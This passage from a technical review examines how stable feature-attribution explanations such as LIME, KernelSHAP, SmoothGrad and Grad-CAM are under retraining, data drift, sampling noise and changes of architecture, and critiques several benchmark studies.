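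The results on noisy data were similar but less clear in places. On HELOC, weights and gradients both changed more as the amount of noise increased. On Adult, smoother activations only slightly affected gradient changes in the fine-tuning tests. Meyer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training a network to an exact minimum.

### Four explanation methods

The theorems cover only input gradients. Meyer and colleagues also tested SmoothGrad, LIME and Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values from sampled feature sets. The next table shows sign agreement for the top three features, followed by the share of test cases in which both models gave the same top three with the same signs. All networks used ReLU and γ = 0.001, and the noise on HELOC and Adult had a standard deviation of 0.1.

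| Method | WHO | HELOC | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.63 / 18% | 0.51 / 7% | 0.87 / 62% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.94 / 91% | 0.94 / 90% | 0.98 / 96% |
| LIME | 0.69 / 27% | 0.63 / 18% | 0.95 / 86% |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.58 / 13% | 0.64 / 19% | 0.88 / 65% |

Only 7% of the HELOC applicants would have kept the same top three reasons, with the same signs, when explained with the input gradient. Results on Adult look much better, partly because it has only six features. Two random top-three lists share half their entries on average when there are six features, and 13% when there are 23.

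SmoothGrad was far more stable than the other methods. Meyer and colleagues attribute this to its averaging over nearby inputs. On WHO, its sign agreement was 0.94 or 0.95 at every setting of γ and β, so the choice of method mattered more than either training setting. But they did not measure faithfulness, and heavy averaging can remove real differences between models along with the unstable ones.

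For LIME and Kernel SHAP, larger γ and smaller β usually helped, though less consistently. Meyer and colleagues suspect that LIME used too few samples. Some of the disagreement between its old and new explanations may therefore be sampling noise that would have appeared even without retraining.

### Algorithmic stability and the path of training

The theory is related to algorithmic stability, a branch of learning theory that studies how much a learning algorithm's output changes when its training data change. Work on algorithmic stability usually compares samples from the same distribution, whereas Meyer and colleagues allow the distribution to shift.

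A standard argument from that field gives a sharper bound for convex losses. At the old weights, the gradient of the old penalised loss with respect to the weights is zero. Let M be the largest rate at which this gradient changes as a record moves. The new data can then raise its length to at most M·D. Weight decay makes the gradient grow by at least 2γ per unit of distance from the new minimum, so

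‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ ≤ M·D/(2γ).

This bound is proportional to D instead of √D, which makes it much tighter for small shifts. Suppose one record out of 10,000 moves by a distance of 1, so D = 0.0001, and let γ = 0.001 and L₁ = L₂ = M = 1. The linear bound is then 0.05, and the square-root bound is 0.45. If D were a sum of distances, the square-root bound would be 45.

Neither bound depends on the learning rate, the batch size (the number of records used in each update) or the number of epochs, because both assume that training reaches its minimum. Real training stops earlier, so these settings matter. Meyer and colleagues varied them one at a time on HELOC, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and compared one base model with ten retrained models at each setting.

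Higher learning rates and smaller batches made gradients less stable. Reducing the learning rate during training helped, but the strongest reduction stalled training after about 20 epochs. Meyer and colleagues suggest that large steps and frequent, noisy updates give two training runs more chances to diverge. They relate this to a 2016 result by Hardt, Recht and Singer on how learning rate and training time affect the stability of weights.

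Random scatter around a minimum could produce the same pattern. *A Learning Stability Profile for Finite-Dimensional Learning Dynamics* (Katende, 2025) analyses gradient updates with random error on strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least μ in every direction. With a small constant learning rate η, its formula implies that the mean squared distance from the minimum settles at about ησ²/(2μ), where σ² is the variance of the error at the minimum. A smaller η reduces the scatter, as does a larger batch, which lowers σ², and under the assumptions above a larger γ, which raises μ. If the two runs draw different batches, all three changes would therefore make explanations more stable, even on unchanged data.

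Training the base model for longer also reduced stability. A retrained model was most similar to its base after about 20 epochs of retraining, whether the base had trained for 20 epochs or 60, and became less similar after that. If the loss had a unique minimum, the distance between two fully trained models should level off rather than grow. Stopping early may therefore keep the models' explanations closer together, but the developer has to check that the retrained model is accurate enough by then.

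Each retrained model started from the same initial weights as its base model, so these tests don't measure the effect of a new random seed. In the freight study, changing only the seed often changed the neural network's leading features, so a lender who changes both the seed and the data will probably see less stability than in these tests.

### Trees, images and language models

The theory doesn't apply directly to decision trees. A tree's output is constant within each region and jumps at the borders, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is infinite. Meyer and colleagues therefore tested trees empirically on HELOC, using limits on complexity in place of γ and β. Shallower decision trees had more stable explanations when the noise was small, but not reliably when it was large. Random forests were generally much more stable than single trees. For XGBoost, a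 boosted-tree program, stronger regularisation made SHAP explanations more stable but had no clear effect on LIME explanations.

Since 2025, nobody appears to have tested the two theorems on images, language models or trees. Several studies have measured related changes in explanations, but none varies γ against a measured matching distance.

The study closest to the theory's setting, *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026), used isolation forests, which are tree models that flag a transaction as suspicious if a few random splits separate it from the others. In four successive periods of card-fraud data, between 54% and 70% of the 376 features had shifted significantly since the original training period. Ozechi detected no change in the relation between features and fraud. To test the explanations, Ozechi replaced the top five features in each with typical values and measured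 how much the retrained model's score changed. Old explanations still identified features that mattered to the new model, but consistently less well than new explanations did. This gap did not widen over the four periods, but the average shift per feature was small and grew only modestly, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of D.

*Delta-Audit* (Hemmat and Fatemi, 2025) compared pairs of classical models trained on the same data with different settings. The largest redistribution of attributions in the 45 comparisons came from increasing the depth of boosted trees from three to five on breast-cancer data. Retraining with a new depth can therefore change explanations considerably even when D is zero. The theorems exclude this case because they assume one model family and one penalty.

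Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared attribution maps of chest X-rays before and after fine-tuning the main layers of three pretrained networks, with the training data unchanged. They measured how much the highlighted regions overlapped on 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times.

| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
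|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

The most stable network differs between LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, even though both methods are related to Grad-CAM. Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal, although ResNet50V2 ranks last under both methods. Forecasts from architecture therefore still have to be specific to an explanation method, as the large differences between methods in the tabular experiments also suggest.

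In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Dhayalkar (2026) tracked how the ranking of words by attribution changed between epochs while fine-tuning two small language models. The changes shrank as training continued. Dhayalkar also reports that explanations stabilised at epoch 3 in every configuration, but this follows from the definition. The stabilisation point is the first epoch at which the average of the current change and the next one is no higher than the median change. Five epochs give only four changes, and if those changes fall steadily, the stabilisation point is always epoch 3.

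*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) applies Integrated Gradients to a language model before and after fine-tuning and takes the difference between the two attributions. The word "mild" gained the most attribution in all three fine-tuning runs, each with a different seed, even though "headache" ranked first in the fine-tuned model's explanation. A large change in an explanation is therefore not always a sign of random instability.

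The effects of repeated updates on explanations can also accumulate. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports a simulation of 50 rounds of retraining, with features correlated at 0.9 and another 5% of noise added to the data each round. The rank correlation of the feature rankings was 1.00 in the first round, 0.65 in the tenth and 0.18 in the 31st, before recovering to 0.42 in the last. A lender who compares each new model only with its predecessor could miss such a gradual change.

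## How feature count and sampling budget set the noise of SHAP and LIME

Some of the difference between an old and a new model's explanations can be sampling noise. For SHAP and LIME, this noise depends on how many random draws the program makes and how much the model's output varies between them.

### Random draws and the square-root law

KernelSHAP draws subsets of the features and fits a linear model to the outputs. Each feature adds a fixed amount to the linear model's prediction when it is present, and that amount is its attribution. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) gives the probability of drawing a subset of k out of d features as proportional to 1/(k(d − k)), so very small and very large subsets are the most common. With 12 features, 36% of draws contain either a single feature or all but one.

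For each subset of features, KernelSHAP averages the model's outputs over the background rows that fill in the absent features. These rows are often a random sample too, so two runs can differ in their subsets, their background rows or both. LIME's noise comes from the artificial inputs it draws at random, 5,000 by default.

If a single draw has variance s², the sum of n independent draws has variance ns². Dividing the sum by n to get the mean divides the variance by n², so the mean has variance s²/n and standard error s/√n. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many draws.

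KernelSHAP computes its result by regression rather than as a simple mean. Covert and Lee proved that variance is inversely proportional to the number of subsets sampled for a modified version whose only random part is a mean. They could not prove this for the usual version, but in their tests the variance multiplied by the number of subsets stayed constant.

The usual version is also far less noisy. On four datasets, the modified version needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many subsets to reach the same error. This is probably because the linear fit is perfect when the model's output is a sum of separate feature effects. For such a model and a fixed background, the usual version returns exact Shapley values once it has drawn enough different subsets. Its noise comes from interactions, where one feature's effect depends on which others are present.

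Covert and Lee reduced the noise further by drawing each subset together with its complement, the set of all other features. This cut the number of subsets needed by a factor of 2.5 to 14. Pairing removes the noise from interactions between two features, because the part of each interaction that a linear model can't fit has the same value for a subset and its complement, and so cancels. *SIM-Shapley* (2025) instead averages over successive batches of subsets to lower the variance.

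### When the program can go through every subset

With d features there are 2^d subsets, so whether the program can evaluate all of them or has to sample depends on d. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) used 1,500 subsets and 40 background rows to explain a model with 12 features, which took about 2.5 seconds per person. The table shows how long evaluating all the subsets would take at that speed.

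| Features | Subsets | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 2 seconds |
| 12 | 4,096 | 7 seconds |
| 16 | 65,536 | 2 minutes |
| 23 | 8,388,608 | 4 hours |
| 106 | 8 × 10³¹ | 4 × 10²¹ years |

With 12 features, there is little reason to sample. With the 23 features of the HELOC loan data, full enumeration is impractical for a lender with thousands of applicants. The last row shows the number of columns in Patel's data after one-hot encoding, which turns each category into a separate yes-or-no column. Patel kept the count at 12 by encoding the categories inside the model and explaining the original features, so occupation received one attribution instead of 15.

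### Background noise after full enumeration

Evaluating every feature subset does not make SHAP deterministic if the background rows still vary between runs. The Shapley formula is a weighted sum of model outputs, so the attribution for a background of K rows is the average of K attributions, each with one row as the reference. By the square-root law, the noise from sampling the rows therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√K.

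In the loan model, the applicant at (1, 1.1) has Shapley values of (0.5, 1.8) against the reference (0, 0) and (0, 0.3) against (1, 0). Suppose the lender's records split evenly between these two profiles. The applicant's debt score averages 1.05 over the full records, and the single-row scores have a standard deviation of 0.75. With a random background of 100 rows, the debt score has a standard error of 0.075, even though the program evaluates all four feature subsets. Debt still ranks first in every run because its score is higher than the other feature's against both references.

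Feature rankings on real data are often less stable. Hwang and colleagues tested Give Me Some Credit, a consumer-credit dataset with ten features, using a sampling budget large enough to cover all 1,024 feature subsets, so only the background rows differed between runs. With 100 random rows and a transformer network, the top-ranked feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. Selecting rows to match the distribution of the training data reduced this to 32.0%. Increasing a random background from 100 to 1,600 rows should divide the standard error by about four, but the share of run pairs with different top-three lists fell somewhat less, from 49% to 19%.

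Two of their smaller datasets help separate background noise from subset noise. Diabetes has eight features and therefore 256 subsets, all of which the program evaluated. When it also used all 313 training rows as the background, disagreement fell to about zero. German Credit has 16 features and therefore 65,536 subsets, but the program used only 1,024 of them. Even with all 790 training rows as the background, 9% to 13% of run pairs for the two neural networks had different top-three lists. The remaining disagreement must come mainly from the sampling of subsets.

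TreeSHAP, an exact algorithm for decision trees, uses the tree's structure to sum over all feature subsets without listing them. This removes the noise from sampling subsets, but when TreeSHAP uses a background dataset, drawing different rows still changes the result. One variant avoids the random draw by replacing the background rows with counts of training records stored in the tree. The background is still a choice, however, since a lender could instead compare each applicant with approved applicants only.

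If the model outputs a probability, a developer can calculate an upper bound on the noise from background sampling before training. A Shapley value computed against a single background row lies between −1 and 1, so the standard error for K independently drawn rows is at most 1/√K, or 0.1 for 100 rows. This bound is too loose to guarantee a stable ranking. For the confident refusal in German Credit, the four highest median attributions were between 0.038 and 0.055. Over five runs, the score for credit amount varied from 0.018 to 0.088, and its rank varied from first to sixth.

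### LIME's bin edges

By default, LIME divides each numerical feature of a table into four bins at the feature's quartiles in the training data. For every artificial input, it picks one bin per feature at random and draws a value inside that bin. The model receives the value, but LIME's linear fit uses only whether the value lies in the same bin as that of the input being explained.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives the limits of LIME's coefficients as the number of draws grows. When the artificial inputs have nearly equal weights, this limit is the model's mean output when the feature lies in the applicant's bin, minus the mean output when the feature lies in the other three bins.

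The formula uses only the bin that each of the applicant's values falls in, so two applicants in the same bins receive the same explanation apart from sampling noise. Applicants on either side of a bin edge can receive very different explanations. Suppose debts are spread evenly from 0 to 4 and the refusal score equals the debt. The mean scores in the four bins are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. A debt of 1.99 lies in the second bin and gets a coefficient of 1.5 − 2.17 = −0.67, where 2.17 is the mean of the other three bins. A debt of 2.01 lies in the third bin and gets 2.5 − 1.83 = 0.67.

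The sign has reversed although the model is a straight line. LIME's default explanation therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant, even for the smoothest models. Drawing more samples makes the estimate of the jump more precise but does not remove it. The earlier *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) also identifies inputs at a bin edge as the sensitive case and notes that binning obscures the explanation's link to the model's gradient.

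Because the edges depend only on the data, a developer can forecast before training how often inputs will cross them. A shift of one percentile in a feature has about a 3% chance of crossing one of its three inner edges. If every feature shifts independently by one percentile, the chance of at least one crossing is 31% with 12 features and 50% with 23. How much the explanation changes after a crossing depends on the trained model. Turning off the binning removes these jumps.

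Garreau and von Luxburg also prove how many draws are enough for a given accuracy. The number grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, as in the square-root law, but the constants are large. For 12 features and a model that outputs a probability, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence only above 10²⁰ draws, so it can't be used to decide whether the default of 5,000 is enough.

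### Comparing an effect with the noise floor

Patel measured the noise floor, which is how much an attribution changes when the program runs again with nothing else changed, and compared it with the effect of a routine change to the data. The model was a random forest that used American census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Patel kept the trained model fixed and replaced each age with the midpoint of its bin, using 3, 5 or 10 bins with either equal widths or equal numbers of people.

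Patel ran KernelSHAP and LIME on the same 120 people in every condition, with three repeats for KernelSHAP and five for LIME. Patel turned off LIME's own binning, which would have binned the original ages as well. The table shows the median change in the attribution for age. The two methods use different units, so only the ratio of this change to the noise can be compared between them.

| Age bins | SHAP: change | SHAP: change ÷ noise | LIME: change | LIME: change ÷ noise |
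|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 0.0215 | 59 | 0.0073 | 3.2 |
| 5, equal width | 0.0033 | 9.1 | 0.0013 | 0.59 |
| 10, equal width | 0.0012 | 3.4 | 0.0001 | 0.06 |
| 3, equal numbers | 0.0062 | 17 | 0.0026 | 1.15 |
| 5, equal numbers | 0.0036 | 9.9 | 0.0022 | 0.99 |
| 10, equal numbers | 0.0009 | 2.4 | 0.0002 | 0.10 |
| Rerun, original ages | 0.00036 | – | 0.00226 | – |

Binning age changed SHAP's attribution for age by more than its noise floor in all six conditions, but changed LIME's by more than its noise floor in only two. Without the noise floor, the other four LIME changes would also have looked like meaningful effects. Binning may still have had an effect in those four, because Patel compared the binned and original ages using the same random draws, whereas the noise floor comes from comparing different draws.

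The rankings hardly changed, with a median overlap of 1.00 among the top three features in every condition. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. Patel proves that explaining a model that bins age first gives the same KernelSHAP values as explaining the original model at the binned age, with binned background rows. The attribution therefore follows a real change in the model's input, and the SHAP results don't show a fault in the method.

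The noise floor for SHAP is probably too low, because the repeats appear to have redrawn the subsets but not the 40 background rows. SHAP's attributions sum to the person's score minus the average score of the background. If scores had a standard deviation of 0.25, the average over 40 rows would have a standard error of 0.04. Redrawing the rows would spread that error over the 12 attributions. Five of the six SHAP changes in the table are below 0.007 and might not be distinguishable from this noise. The experiment covers only one feature, one dataset and one model.

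### What a pilot run adds

Before training, the developer can use the feature count, the encoding and the budget to work out whether the program will need to sample subsets and by what factor a larger budget will reduce the noise. The amount of noise depends on how the trained model's output varies over subsets and background rows, so estimating it requires a pilot run.

Covert and Lee use a pilot run to forecast how many subsets a full run needs. They measure error as the largest standard error divided by the range between the highest and lowest Shapley values. If a pilot with m subsets has an error of r, reaching a smaller error t takes about m(r/t)² subsets. For example, if 500 subsets give an error of 5%, reaching 1% takes about 12,500. In their tests, the forecasts were too high at first and became more accurate with more samples.

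This target does not ensure that two features with nearly equal scores keep the same order from run to run. To study that order, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran each method 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four datasets and estimated the distribution of every feature's score. The separation of two features is 1 minus the ratio of the area under both distribution curves to the area under at least one of them. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. An explanation's k-stability is the largest k for which every pair among the top k features has a separation of at least 0.9.

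If the two scores follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means Δ apart, the separation is

(2Φ(z) − 1)/Φ(z), with z = Δ/(2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A separation of 0.9 requires Δ to be about 2.67σ. If the errors are independent, a single run then puts the two features in the wrong order about 3% of the time, and two runs disagree about 6% of the time.

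Suppose a pilot run with 1,000 subsets gives two features scores that are 0.008 apart, each with a standard error of 0.006. A separation of 0.9 requires a standard error of 0.003, so the full run needs 4,000 subsets. If there are 23 features instead of 12 and their scores fill the same range, the average gap between neighbouring scores is half as wide, so the same separation takes four times as many subsets. In simulations by Conti and colleagues, k-stability fell as they put more features into a fixed range of importance.

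The pilot run should include many applicants, because both the noise and the gaps vary between them. A confident prediction does not guarantee a stable ranking. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, Hwang and colleagues found that, for several kinds of model, rankings could vary more for confident predictions than for uncertain ones.

The pilot also has to redraw everything that will vary in use, such as the background data. For random forests, Conti and colleagues found SHAP at least as k-stable as LIME on 74% to 100% of inputs, depending on the dataset. On their diabetes data, SHAP's scores were practically identical in every run, which they attribute to the large sample size. However, the usual version of that dataset has only eight features, so a modest sampling budget covers every subset. They also seem to have kept the background fixed. Hwang and colleagues redrew the background for a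 different model on what appear to be the same medical records, and the top feature changed in 5.9% of comparisons.

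## Whether dataset properties and architecture predict stability in benchmarks

The theory so far suggests that the data and the architecture affect stability. Benchmarks can show whether these effects are strong enough to predict stability on real data. In most benchmarks, researchers run the explanation methods and then look for properties that correlate with the scores.

### Feature count on 32 tabular datasets

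In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression, a random forest and an XGBoost model on each of 32 classification datasets from TabArena, a curated collection of tables. They explained the models with LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its mean.

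To measure input robustness, they moved each input slightly in 20 random ways and recorded how much the explanation changed. Average sensitivity is the mean of these changes and maximum sensitivity is the largest, so lower values mean more stable explanations. Where possible, they tested five inputs per class that all three models classified correctly and five that all three got wrong.

All their measures correlated positively with the number of features. The strongest correlation, 0.71, was with what they call complexity, the entropy of the explanation:

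−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is feature i's share of the total attribution. This correlation is partly built in, because the largest possible entropy for d features is ln d. Suppose one feature receives half the credit and the others share the rest equally. The entropy is 1.79 with 10 features and 2.99 with 100, although the main feature's share is the same. Dividing by ln d would remove the effect of the higher ceiling, and in this example the entropy would then fall from 0.78 to 0.65.

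Pereira and colleagues describe the link between feature count and average sensitivity as weak to moderate. If each of the 32 datasets counts once, a correlation must exceed about 0.35 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level. Even with a correlation of 0.5, a linear forecast's typical error would be only 13% smaller than the error from always guessing the average.

The number of features may also be the wrong quantity to correlate. The program turned every category into a separate yes-or-no column before training, and it seems to have explained those columns instead of the original features. The published entropies are indirect evidence of this. Pereira and colleagues sorted their models into ten bands by F1 score, which combines precision and recall. In five bands, some entropies exceed 5.01, which is possible only with more than 150 columns. Each dataset has three models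 and can appear in at most three bands, so at least two datasets had more than 150 columns, although only one has more than 150 original features.

That dataset has 1,776 features, yet LIME and KernelSHAP used 200 samples for it, as for all the others. A linear fit with 1,776 coefficients and 200 data points has many equally good solutions, so the result depends heavily on which samples are drawn or on the penalty that selects among the solutions. Unless the program reuses its random draws, the difference between the explanations of an input and its perturbed copy includes sampling noise. The study reports no reruns on unchanged inputs, so it has no noise floor like the one Patel measured.

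Sampling noise could help explain why KernelSHAP did so badly. Its average sensitivity was between 0.89 and 1.46 in every band, compared with 0.02 to 0.64 for feature ablation, which draws no samples. LIME also draws samples, but its average sensitivity was only 0.12 to 0.45, possibly because of its settings. LIME gave substantial weight only to samples very close to the input, and random samples in a wide table rarely fall that close. The penalty in its linear fit then pulls the coefficients towards zero, where they can hardly change. LIME also had the lowest faithfulness in most bands.

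Some of the sensitivity figures are inconsistent. LIME's mean maximum sensitivity is below its mean average sensitivity in four of the 20 combinations of F1 band and input group, but the largest of 20 changes can't be smaller than their average. The two scores must come from different perturbations or different scales.

Pereira and colleagues conclude that dataset complexity and feature distributions seem to be the main influences on explanation quality. They inferred complexity from the feature count and the entropy of the explanations instead of measuring it directly, for instance by the shape of the boundary between classes. Models with higher F1 scores tended to have more sensitive explanations. Because those explanations also had higher entropy, Pereira and colleagues attribute this pattern to more complex datasets. But entropy describes the explanation rather than the dataset, and it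 rises with the number of columns even if the task is easy.

### Earlier studies of data properties

The claim that complex data cause problems for explanations goes back at least to *Does Dataset Complexity Matters for Model Explainers?* by Ribeiro, Silva and colleagues (2021). They trained a random forest and a gradient-boosted model on each of 41 datasets, then used six tools to rank the features of each of the 82 models. That makes 492 rankings, so the 592 in the abstract is an error. They grouped the datasets by 15 properties, including size, feature count and class balance. Rankings from different tools hardly correlated in the group they call complex, while correlations in the group they call simple ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative.

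These results concern agreement between tools, not robustness.

Chance could produce much of the difference between the groups. The rank correlation between two unrelated rankings of d features has a standard deviation of 1/√(d − 1), which is 0.58 for four features and 0.13 for 60. So datasets with few features would show strong positive and negative correlations even if the tools' rankings were unrelated. Ribeiro and colleagues say that the correlations do not depend on the number of features, but they also describe the complex group as having above-average feature counts. The labels on their lists of datasets seem to be swapped, since Sonar, with 60 features, is listed as simple and Haberman, with three, as complex.

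Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) had better control over the data in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*. They generated 24 datasets with two features each, varied the correlation between the features from 0 to 1, and reversed 0%, 25% or 50% of the labels. The label depended on both features in half the datasets and on only one in the rest. Label noise lowered the scores from all six explanation methods they tested. It had the largest effect on Tree Interpreter, which divides a tree's output among the features along the path to a leaf. When the label depended on both features, correlation made SHAP's scores for the second feature larger and less stable.

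The effect of correlation also depended on the model, so a developer needs to know both to forecast the attributions. In the noise-free datasets where only the first feature determined the label, a random forest assigned 16% of its built-in importance to the second feature at a correlation of 0 and 51% at a correlation of 1. A single decision tree assigned the second feature no importance at either correlation.

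Ayad and colleagues also compared each input's explanation with those of its neighbours in four real datasets. Lower scores in the table mean more stable explanations. Local surrogate is a method related to LIME that chooses the neighbourhood differently.

| Dataset | Features | KernelSHAP | LIME | Local surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 11 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Heart Diagnosis | 13 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
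| German Credit Risk | 23 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Cervical Cancer | 35 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

KernelSHAP's explanations become less stable as the feature count rises, but LIME's are most stable on the dataset with 23 features. Four datasets are too few to establish a trend, especially since they also differ in class balance and in size, from 303 to 32,561 records. The most stable method also varies by dataset.

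### More varied data can help one method and hurt another

Event logs provide a larger test of whether varied data make explanations unstable. A process monitor uses the events recorded so far to predict how a running case, such as a loan application, will end. In *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026) compared their own method, AC4PM, with LIME and KernelSHAP on 22 event-log datasets. AC4PM searches the training cases and 100 simulated ones for small sets of changed events that alter the prediction, and scores each event by the size of the smallest such set that contains it.

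They trained a neural network and an XGBoost model on each dataset. For ten cases per dataset, they ran each explanation method ten times with different seeds, so the results measure sampling noise. The stability index is 1 if every run gives the same explanation. The table shows the index's rank correlation with two properties of the data.

| Property of the data | Model | AC4PM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
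| Number of distinct event sequences | Neural network | 0.44 | −0.32 |
| Number of distinct event sequences | XGBoost | 0.49 | −0.09 |
| Mean length of a case | Neural network | 0.22 | −0.66 |
| Mean length of a case | XGBoost | 0.18 | −0.16 |

As the data became more varied, AC4PM tended to become more stable and LIME tended to become less stable. A forecast that complex data reduce stability would therefore be in the wrong direction for AC4PM. For LIME, it would be somewhat useful with the neural network but almost useless with XGBoost.

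Yaacov and colleagues argue that more data dilute the effect of AC4PM's simulated cases, which are its only random part. This explanation is incomplete, because the two hospital datasets have 77,525 cases each, so 100 simulated cases should hardly matter, but AC4PM's index for the neural network was only 0.80 and 0.86. Yaacov and colleagues attribute LIME's decline to the growing number of columns, since the encoding adds columns when cases are longer and when there are more types of event.

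The published tables allow a rough check of whether the number of columns predicts LIME's stability. The number of columns is roughly the number of event types times the length of the longest case. The rank correlation between this product and LIME's stability is about −0.5 for the neural network and about zero for XGBoost. LIME was applied to the same columns for both models, so the column count alone can't explain its instability.

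KernelSHAP ran out of memory on 12 of the 22 datasets. Yaacov and colleagues say its stability followed a similar trend to AC4PM's. But on the ten datasets it completed, the rank correlation between its stability and the number of distinct sequences is about −0.4 for the neural network and close to zero for XGBoost.

All these correlations are less certain than 22 datasets would suggest. The datasets come from only nine event logs, and several contain the same cases with different outcomes to predict. The index also measures overlap between sets of events, which tends to be high when the sets are large. On one dataset, LIME's explanations contained 89% of the events in a case on average. Two sets of that size must share at least 78% of the case's events, even if chosen at random.

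A comparison within one dataset avoids some of these problems. In *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics*, Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) encoded the same event logs in different ways and generated ten explanations per case for XGBoost models. One encoding used columns that summarised all the events so far, and another used separate columns for each event. They trained a separate model for each case length under both encodings.

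On a log of loan applications, the summaries used at most 134 columns, and the stability of LIME's top ten features was 0.57. With separate columns for each event, the number of columns reached 1,654 and stability fell to 0.24. On a log of hospital patients with sepsis, the same change lowered stability from 0.50 to 0.33. This is better evidence that additional columns make LIME less stable, and the developer can act on it because she chooses the encoding.

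Even so, LIME's stability did not always fall as the number of columns rose. A single model for sepsis cases of every length had 274 columns and a LIME stability of 0.20, lower than that of the separate models, which had up to 535 columns. SHAP's stability was 1.00 throughout, probably because the program used TreeSHAP instead of KernelSHAP.

### Three image networks and the argument about pairs

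Elangovan and Ting make the most explicit case against forecasting stability from architecture alone. In the chest X-ray study described earlier, InceptionV3's attribution maps changed least under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201's changed least under Grad-CAM++. All three networks had almost the same AUC (0.995 to 0.998), a measure of how well a model separates the classes, though DenseNet201 was less accurate than the other two (93.6% against 97.3%). Elangovan and Ting conclude that stability is a property of the model and attribution method together. They compare claiming stability without naming the attribution method to claiming statistical significance without naming the test.

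The study compares maps from before and after fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether similar X-rays receive similar maps or whether networks trained with different seeds produce similar maps for the same X-ray.

A single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that the same network is most stable under every method, but it can't show how often the ranking changes between methods.

The study's six published overlap scores, for three networks under two methods each, allow a more direct test of stability. Splitting the variation in these scores with the usual sums of squares attributes 82% to the network, 13% to the method and 5% to the particular pairing of network and method. The pairing's share reflects how much the effect of switching methods differs between networks.

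The choice of stability measure matters more than the choice between LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++. The overlap score compares the regions of each map that are above a fixed threshold. Elangovan and Ting also calculated the correlation between the full maps. ResNet50V2 was the most stable network under both methods by correlation (0.40 for LayerCAM and 0.51 for Grad-CAM++) but the least stable under both by overlap. A forecast of whether this network is more or less stable than others would therefore have to specify the measure.

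The ranking of the networks also depends on how the study combines diseases. It gives rare classes more weight, so tuberculosis accounts for 53% of the score but only about 4% of the test images (roughly 140 X-rays). When the method changed, InceptionV3's overlap fell from 0.72 to 0.40 for COVID-19, but only from 0.77 to 0.73 for lung opacity. With different proportions of diseases, the top two networks might not have changed places.

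Elangovan and Ting hypothesize that DenseNet's dense connections make it stable across methods, because its average overlap was almost the same under both. But the two methods could produce equal averages while highlighting different regions, and a network with equally low overlap under both would seem just as stable. The study also trained only one network of each type. Its small p-values come from 2,430 images, so they are evidence only that these particular networks differ. Attributing the difference to architecture would require training each architecture with several seeds.

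The event-log results support the argument about pairs better than the X-rays do. These are the average stability indices on the ten datasets where KernelSHAP finished for both models, calculated from the tables of Yaacov and colleagues:

| Model | AC4PM | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| XGBoost | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Changing the model reverses the ranking of the three methods. Averaged over both models, each method scores about 0.83, so knowing only the method would not help a developer. In the same split of the variation, the model accounts for about 54%, the combination of model and method for 46%, and the method alone for almost nothing. But three datasets from one family of logs account for most of KernelSHAP's poor result with the neural network. On those datasets, its index was between 0.23 and 0.34 with the neural network and between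 0.77 and 0.97 with XGBoost.

The stability ranking of datasets depends less on the model for AC4PM than for LIME. Yaacov and colleagues found that AC4PM's stability indices for the two models had a rank correlation of 0.88 across the 22 datasets, compared with about 0.43 for LIME. A developer could therefore use results from one model to predict which datasets will be difficult for AC4PM with another, but such predictions would be much less reliable for LIME.

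LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ both use gradients at a convolutional layer, so they may behave more alike than LIME and SHAP do. Tests with more varied methods could show larger pair effects on images too. Elangovan and Ting's advice to name the attribution method in any claim of stability is sound whatever the size of these effects.

### Counting only unchanged predictions

Differences in how robust classifiers' predictions are can also confound comparisons between architectures. If a perturbation changes the predicted class, the explanation should change too, so a classifier with fragile predictions can appear to have fragile explanations. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) addresses this by counting only perturbations that leave the predicted class unchanged.

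One benchmark tested Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, Grad-CAM and LIME on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, using about 70,000 images from CIFAR-10, ImageNet and MS-COCO. Each image was rotated by 15 degrees, shifted by 20 pixels, brightened, compressed or given added noise. The benchmark's score averages a measure of visual similarity, a rescaled rank correlation and the overlap of the 100 highest values.

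Grad-CAM was the most stable method on all three datasets, which is evidence that some differences between methods hold across datasets, even if others depend on the pair. However, part of Grad-CAM's stability may reflect its low resolution, because it starts from a coarse grid and enlarges it to the size of the image. For a ResNet-50 the grid is 7 × 7, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels, and a shift of 20 pixels is smaller than a cell.

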